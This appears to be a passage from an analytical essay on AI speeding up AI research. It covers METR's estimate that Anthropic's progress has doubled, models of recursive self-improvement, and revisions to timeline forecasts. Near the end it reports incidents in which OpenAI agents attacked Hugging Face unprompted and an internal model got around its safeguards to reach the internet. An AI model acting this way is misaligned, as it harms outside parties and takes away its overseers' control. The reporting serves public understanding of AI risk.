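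METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they still disagreed among themselves. METR had previously thought such an acceleration unlikely, because each further advance takes more work and progress depends so much on how fast a company can add computing power.

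The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump, with Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. He finds that argument untenable once the unreleased models are included, and notes that they raise the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

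The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Estimates like this can also depend heavily on one or two models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own figures for the speed-up in its index ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 around the time of Mythos Preview.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. It offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of the acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, so including them could hide a real acceleration. The best public score on Epoch AI's index has climbed fairly steadily since late 2024, so at least some of Anthropic's gain may have been catching up with competitors.

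### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, an estimate it reached largely by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. 80,000 Hours lists a hiring spree, a store of new data and a major research breakthrough as other candidates. Any of these could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part then. But none of the three explains why the fast pace has lasted a year.

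The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR had already criticized such polls when Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) called the survey results weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. In its November assessment, METR again describes the self-reports as hard to interpret and says only that they are consistent with a doubling.

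Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that individual gains of 12 times can fit with overall progress that is only twice as fast. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so all the extra progress has to come from methods improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because a year of faster progress has also used up easy ideas sooner.

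That is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement is weak evidence because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. Her figure also falls quickly if AI caused only part of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate would be 1.2 without AI. AI has then sped up research by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If better methods provided 0.6 of the old rate and the other 0.4 is unchanged, better methods contribute 1.6 now and would contribute 0.8 without AI, so AI has doubled their rate of improvement. By Cotra's squaring rule, this requires a fourfold gain in labour before any allowance for harder ideas, so the staff's 12 would be considerably too high.

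The same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. Most of METR's range is therefore above what outsiders expected at the start of the year.

The timing also casts doubt on the 80%. METR says AI's contribution has grown over the year, but the index appears to have risen in a fairly straight line since October 2025. If both are right, the other causes of progress must have weakened about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could easily happen, because new data or a single breakthrough speeds up progress only for a while. But a steepening line would have been much better evidence for feedback. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and it lists these among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

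The people METR interviewed said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Its finding is consistent with the 26% in Anthropic's automation index if the work that Claude leads is mostly less critical, or if supervisors still make the important decisions.

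METR has little confidence in its finding that nothing would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of its reasons for the 80% figure. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

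McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He adds that METR was free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them match his. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full.

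His reason is plausible, and it would be odd for a company that has called for slower progress to publish instructions for faster progress. But his reason applies less well to a single number for how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, which would reveal very little about its methods.

In a text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. So the redacted pages probably do not contain proof that would settle the matter.

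There is some indirect evidence that the non-public versions contain more than the public one. METR's team expected to find that Anthropic had not accelerated much, but changed its mind after seeing the data. This makes its conclusion more credible than if the data had confirmed what it expected. The whole team could still be wrong, particularly since Anthropic chose what to show it. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and put some subjects off limits in interviews. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also did part of the data collection and analysis.

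Anthropic might want to tilt the result in either direction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress. The same evidence gives regulators a reason to intervene and could oblige the company to take expensive precautions under its own policy. Its public statements so far have erred on the low side.

### One company, on well-specified tasks

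The assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI keeps its own capabilities index, and the contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on self-improvement. But no outside group seems to have studied OpenAI's research the way METR studied Anthropic's. OpenAI's index has risen only a little faster than the scores of the best public models, so if its agents help its researchers as much as Claude helps Anthropic's, the effect is hard to see in the index.

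A factor of two may therefore not apply to the whole field. Anthropic may have got more out of AI than its competitors have, in which case they could catch up by copying its methods. Or Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which METR lists as a reason its estimate of the acceleration could be too high.

The estimate is also limited to tasks with clear instructions and results that a program or a grader can check. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic is improving on broader and vaguer work. METR has sometimes seen the AECI understate gains in real-world usefulness, so the speedup on such work could be larger or smaller than the estimate. This uncertainty is the most important gap in the evidence for STEM-capable AI, because the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were already good at engineering but failed at judging their results. A company that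 doubles its rate of progress on checkable tasks will reach STEM-capable AI sooner, but it will halve the remaining time only if judgement also improves twice as fast.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic plans to protect its models better against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches the threshold.

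Anthropic's reported speedup came close to that threshold over the autumn but did not reach it. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less firm and gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97.

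In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, though Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5. In its early November filing to sell shares, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR judged that the public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Based on the published evidence, Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

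The September system card and METR's November assessment conflict less than they seem to. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7, which is consistent with "at least 1.5" but falls short of a doubling due to AI. METR also had data from models that finished training around the time of the card or later. The baselines differ too. METR compares the present with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. If that pace was 25% higher than METR's average, METR's factor of 2 becomes 1.6 by the policy's measure.

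Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on how one reads the policy. One can reasonably say it has if the policy requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. If AI alone must have doubled progress, METR's best guess of 1.7 falls slightly short. The difference matters for the company's obligations but hardly changes a forecast, since 1.7 and 2 are both well inside METR's range.

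McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against the policy. The analysis would be most useful to forecasters if it gave the company's estimate of how fast it would now be progressing without AI, and scores for several more months of models. If AI's help is compounding, those scores should soon rise faster than the straight line that fits the past year's scores.

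## Models of AI speeding up AI research

METR's estimate of a doubling describes Anthropic's pace in October 2026. A forecaster can't turn it into a date for STEM-capable AI without knowing how that pace will change as AI does more of the research. Economists and forecasters have built models of this feedback, most of them around one equation. The equation gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating, but nobody has measured its inputs well enough to say whether AI research meets that condition.

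### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

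where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size improves efficiency half as fast, in percentage terms, each time efficiency doubles.

The ratio *r* = λ/β is the return to research effort. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the benefit of extra effort exactly cancels the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Efficiency then doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's growth rate gives an estimate of *r*.

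Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. In the simplest version, doubling software efficiency doubles the research those computers do, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises with *A* if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

With λ equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, that factor is about 0.89, and the doubling times add up to about nine times the first one (1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + …). If the first doubling took four months, efficiency would in theory become infinite in about three years. If *r* is 0.8, the factor is about 1.19, and the doubling times grow without limit.

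| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.0 | The same | 5.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7.3 | 24.6 | No limit |

*Total time, in units of the first doubling.*

Whether *r* is above or below 1 makes a bigger difference when more doublings are needed. If STEM-capable AI is five doublings beyond AI that can do all AI research, and the first doubling takes four months, the wait is 16 months in the top row and 29 months in the bottom row. If it is ten doublings beyond, the wait is about two years in the top row and about eight years in the bottom row.

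No real process would reach the limit in the top row, because infinite efficiency would mean training a capable model with no computation. Some parts of the software already have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can improve only twofold. Developers also have to train a new model before they benefit from better software, and training takes time however quickly they find improvements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added this delay to the AI Futures Project's model, which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

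### Estimates of r

Past studies agree that ideas in AI get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Erdil and others at Epoch AI, and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Both groups estimate that β is above zero, which means a research staff of constant size would progress ever more slowly. *r* could still be above 1 if λ is larger than β.

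Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of about 1 by assuming that training efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, which put *r* on either side of the threshold. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models gives an *r* of about 0.8, while an estimate of tenfold a year for every stage of building a model gives about 2.1. The research inputs are also uncertain, because companies publish little about what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour.

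Davidson and his Forethought colleague Thomas Houlden also start from trends in efficiency. According to the AI Futures Project, they then raise their estimate because better software makes a model of fixed size more capable, as well as reducing the compute needed for a model of fixed ability. This adjustment is sensible but hard to make precisely, because it requires deciding how many extra researchers a smarter researcher is worth.

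### Bottlenecks

If AI does 80% of the work in a research project instantly and people do the other 20% as slowly as before, the project goes only five times faster. For it to go twenty times faster, AI would have to do 95% of the work. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody rearranges the work. A company with unlimited programming but few senior scientists would choose projects that need more programming and less of the scientists' time.

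The same limit applies to what AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI eliminated the computation that process needs, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs.

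Computing power for experiments may limit AI research more than human labour does. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into released models. A million AIs doing research would have to share the same computers, so their effect on progress would depend on how far careful thought can replace trial and error.

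Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the supply of experiments stays the same, and the two inputs are initially equally important. With an elasticity of 1, total research effort rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it only doubles, and adding more labour would not raise it further. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. An experiment that gave research teams random amounts of labour and computing would be much more informative, though expensive.

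More AI researchers working at once can't always replace researchers working one after another. In the growth equation, this limit to parallel work lowers λ and therefore *r*. In July 2026 Phil Trammell published a report for Epoch AI on how such limits could delay runaway growth even after AI has automated research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the report.

Better training methods may need larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new methods stop helping once they are too advanced for the available computing power. Research that improved only software would then stall until somebody built more data centres. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so for now the need for more computing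 power would slow the feedback without stopping it. Local opposition could slow it further, since it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Money can strengthen the feedback, because a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is clearly happening within AI companies already, but leave it out of their main calculation because the larger economic effects take longer.

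### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They tested for this using Epoch AI's capabilities index, in three steps:

1. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective computation, which developers can get from 15% better software.
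2. With *r* at about 1, getting 15% better software takes about 15% more research effort.
3. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher adds at least 15% to research effort.

They then looked at how much each point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. The true figure is probably below 9%, because staff tend to overrate their gains and labour is only part of research effort. If labour and experiments matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, which is less than 5% a point.

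They concluded in September that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is consistent with this, because feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the feedback is 0.6 of the 15% threshold, so each 1% gain in software efficiency would lead to a further 0.6%, then a further 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. The feedback could therefore make long-run growth in software efficiency up to 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, for as long as staff and computing kept growing. If they stopped growing, progress would gradually fade.

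The average over 16 points may also understate what the latest points add. In polls of Anthropic's staff later in 2026, the reported gain doubled between one leading model and its successor. If the successor was five points better, each point added about 15%, which is the threshold. The polls are poor evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the difference was five points. But the example illustrates how quickly this calculation could go out of date.

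Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce STEM-capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help to improve AI software from broad abilities that matter elsewhere. The feedback needs only the narrow ones, so software efficiency could rise greatly while AI remained mediocre at geology or drug design, because those fields lack cheap tests or enough data. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. But a very good narrow system might find a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every science.

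### How the AI Futures Model works

Davidson built an early computer model of this feedback in 2023. It divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more computation AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. He expected AGI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with up-to-date growth rates. Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, gives 2034.

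Both of those models take the amount of computation that AGI requires from comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Model uses measurements of AI systems instead. It tracks effective compute, the computation in the leading company's training runs multiplied by software efficiency, through three stages:

1. AI gradually takes over programming, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. At that point the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
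2. AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. This is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
3. AI alone improves AI, perhaps as far as TED-AI and then superintelligence.

Research taste matters so much in the model because experiments are scarce. Once programming takes almost no effort, more of it adds little, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the median simulation of December 2025, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. This nearly matches the case of *r* = 0.8 in the basic model. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

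The model's estimates for science in general are less secure than its estimates for AI research, because they depend on a step from ability at AI research to general ability that the paper describes as "very rough".

#### The three anchors

The model's date for the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute that milestone requires. At first the forecasters estimated this by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length they thought an Automated Coder would need. They assumed that the trend was super-exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. They reasoned that AI which outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity.

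The date depends largely on how quickly the doubling time is assumed to shrink. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each is 5% shorter, that takes 80 months. METR's data are too noisy to distinguish the two. The doubling time shortened after 2024, but Kokotajlo thought this was more likely due to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, since scores on other tests also began improving faster. Replacing his super-exponential curve with an exponential one delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster recent trend.

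In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. They extend that trend to the revenue they expect the leading company to have when it builds an Automated Coder.

The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's lowest plausible value, the same method would give spring 2030. The date depends more on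 the doubling time than on the starting uplift, and the evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but he used his judgement to choose the uncertain numbers in each anchor, and all three feed into the same model. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

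### Four sets of forecasts in twelve months

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | New evidence | Changes in the modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, 2032 | 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | Diminishing returns, limited experiments, slower growth in staff and computing |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | Long horizons for new models | Kokotajlo required a shorter horizon |
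| August 2026 | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Automated Coder, January 2030 | Staff surveys and revenue | New anchors; an explicit assumption that nobody slows development |
| November 2026 | SAR, 2027 | SAR, 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Simulations selected to match METR's estimate |

The change in December 2025 was mostly a correction to the modelling. The project's earlier model accompanied *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. With Lifland's settings, the new model moved a similar coding milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. Around two years of that delay came from giving less weight to AI's help before coding is fully automatic, and only about seven months came from disappointing data. The old model had left out diminishing returns, which amounts to setting β to zero, and a programming error had exaggerated AI's help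 in the intermediate years. Kokotajlo's date moved less, from 2027 to 2029, judging by a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog.

New evidence mattered more in April. METR's revised tasks and the latest models both pointed to faster growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling times from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he requires from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so this change was partly a response to evidence too. With a constant doubling time of four months, it alone brings his date forward by about six months, out of a total change of roughly a year and a half.

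In August both medians moved earlier by about half a year. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some had not assumed before. They disagree about the long run much more than their medians show. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, whereas Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

#### Grading AI 2027

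The forecasters also compare events with the scenario they published in 2025. Early in 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mainly from test scores and data centre construction, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

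By August the forecasters had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so part of the rise may come from that change rather than from faster progress. The disputed measure, uplift, matters most for feedback, because a company can build data centres on schedule without AI doing any of its research.

#### The November revision

In November that measure seemed to jump. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that occurs five months later in *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

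They reached these dates by several methods. A straight-line extension of the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains its staff report gave mid-2028. None of these three methods assumes further acceleration from feedback, so the early dates depend mainly on the recent pace continuing. Another method extended the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research, and gave a date between July and December 2027. Cunningham and colleagues had found in September that this amount was too low.

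The forecasters also ran their full model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the simulations selected using the November condition alone.

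Selecting simulations in this way treats METR's estimate as correct. The August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. METR's findings would raise that probability above 50% only if they were at least 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one. The published evidence is probably not that strong, since METR's range for the overall acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters evidently trusted METR more than their own model. That is defensible, because many of the model's settings were guesses, but it means the November dates rely heavily on one report that readers cannot fully check.

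Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, since much of the evidence had been available for months.

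### Other forecasts that rely on feedback

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. This milestone is close to SAR. Clark can see internal evidence that outsiders can't, but he has a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems safe, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, unless somebody slows development. STEM-capable AI is a far less demanding milestone, so his chance for it should be higher. In lectures the same month, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026),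 he said that much faster progress was likely within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. This is a change of emphasis from 2018, when he wrote one of the best-known arguments for a gradual transition.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2040 for transformative AI, her last widely circulated forecast with a date. None of the evidence on feedback existed then. She recently judged that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which suggests that she would now give an earlier date, but she does not seem to have published one.

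Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his emphasis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still thinks the lack of continual learning makes present systems less productive, but he expects feedback to produce superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, AI can do the research that fixes its main weakness while it still has that weakness, because research on learning methods doesn't require the researcher to learn the way people do.

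Most of the November forecasts were made at least partly in response to METR's assessment, so if METR is wrong about the acceleration, many of them are too early for the same reason. In August 2025, the eight AI-forecasting experts and ten superforecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mostly thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely.

### The case for a slower feedback

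Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than he had expected when they debated the evidence in late November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A straight line from 20% at the end of 2028 to 50% in 2040 gives a little under 40% by the end of 2035. This line joins two different milestones, but both are harder to reach than STEM-capable AI, so even Erdil's sceptical views are compatible with a substantial chance of STEM-capable AI by 2035.

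Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that AI is contributing as much as the November forecasts assume. He notes that agents have short time horizons on real research inside OpenAI and Google, and that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not determine how much AI contributed.

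Short horizons on real work don't rule out a large speed-up, because people can divide research into short jobs and check the results. But they make it harder to believe that AI will replace those people within a year. Imas and Garicano's finding raises the more basic question of whether extra spending or AI's own help caused most of the acceleration METR measured. If spending did, Anthropic's pace should fall back when its budget stops growing so quickly. If AI's help did, the fast pace should last longer, and the gains per dollar of research should keep rising with each new model.

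## How much the estimates for 2035 and 2100 should move

If AI makes AI research faster, an estimate based on the old pace is too low. How much to raise it depends most of all on how much progress is still needed to build STEM-capable AI, which nobody can measure. It also depends on how much of AI's help the estimate already includes, and on how far accidents and politics slow the work.

### Estimates that already include AI's help

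METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. A forecaster who extends that year's trend to 2035, then doubles the rate because AI has doubled the pace of research, counts AI's help twice and so assumes four times the old pace.

To avoid this, she should divide the trend's rate by the average amount AI sped up research over the years the trend covers, then multiply by the speed-up she expects in future. If AI sped up research 1.15-fold on average between 2024 and 2026, and she expects 1.7-fold from now on, the trend should rise about 1.5 times as fast as before. If her trend covers only the past year, and AI sped up research 1.5-fold on average that year, the trend should rise only about 1.1 times as fast.

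Much of the acceleration in AI since 2024 may have come from one change of method rather than from AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these came out in 2024, when AI was contributing little to research. Someone who credits the whole acceleration to feedback may therefore overestimate how much it will compound.

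| Estimate | AI's help already in it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates from the history of technology | None | The full speed-up |
| Trends that end in 2024 | Almost none | The full speed-up |
| Trends from 2024 to 2026 | A little, mostly towards the end | Most of the speed-up |
| Trends from the past year | Most of today's help | Only for growth in that help |
| AI researchers' date for automating all occupations | Probably none | The full speed-up, though the wording of the question matters more |
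| The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Some | Part of the speed-up |
| Forecasts by the AI Futures Project's full model, Clark, Christiano and Patel | All that the forecaster expects | None |

Even strong feedback can't save much time when little work remains. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues include a full model, which allows for further acceleration, and a straight-line extension of research taste, which doesn't. The full model's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is only five to seven months earlier. Even this gap overstates the effect of further feedback, because the full model usually also starts from better research taste.

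### Accidents, pauses and politics

Faster progress also leads to reactions that slow it down. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the pause came after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

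In July, before most of this became public, 1,386 staff at the companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement says that these tools don't yet exist and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

In September Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time well. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. White's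 *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes a mixed response from policymakers around the world.

#### What the companies have done since October

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). Competitors are so close that if Anthropic alone stopped for two years, one of them would probably build STEM-capable AI only a few months later than Anthropic would have.

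Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the time lost to the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a training run "for more than a month", and it released new models on 9 November as usual. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. I agree, but a training delay that began in the autumn would affect the models of 2027, so we can't use the November releases to judge how much it slowed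 Anthropic.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to improve its successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

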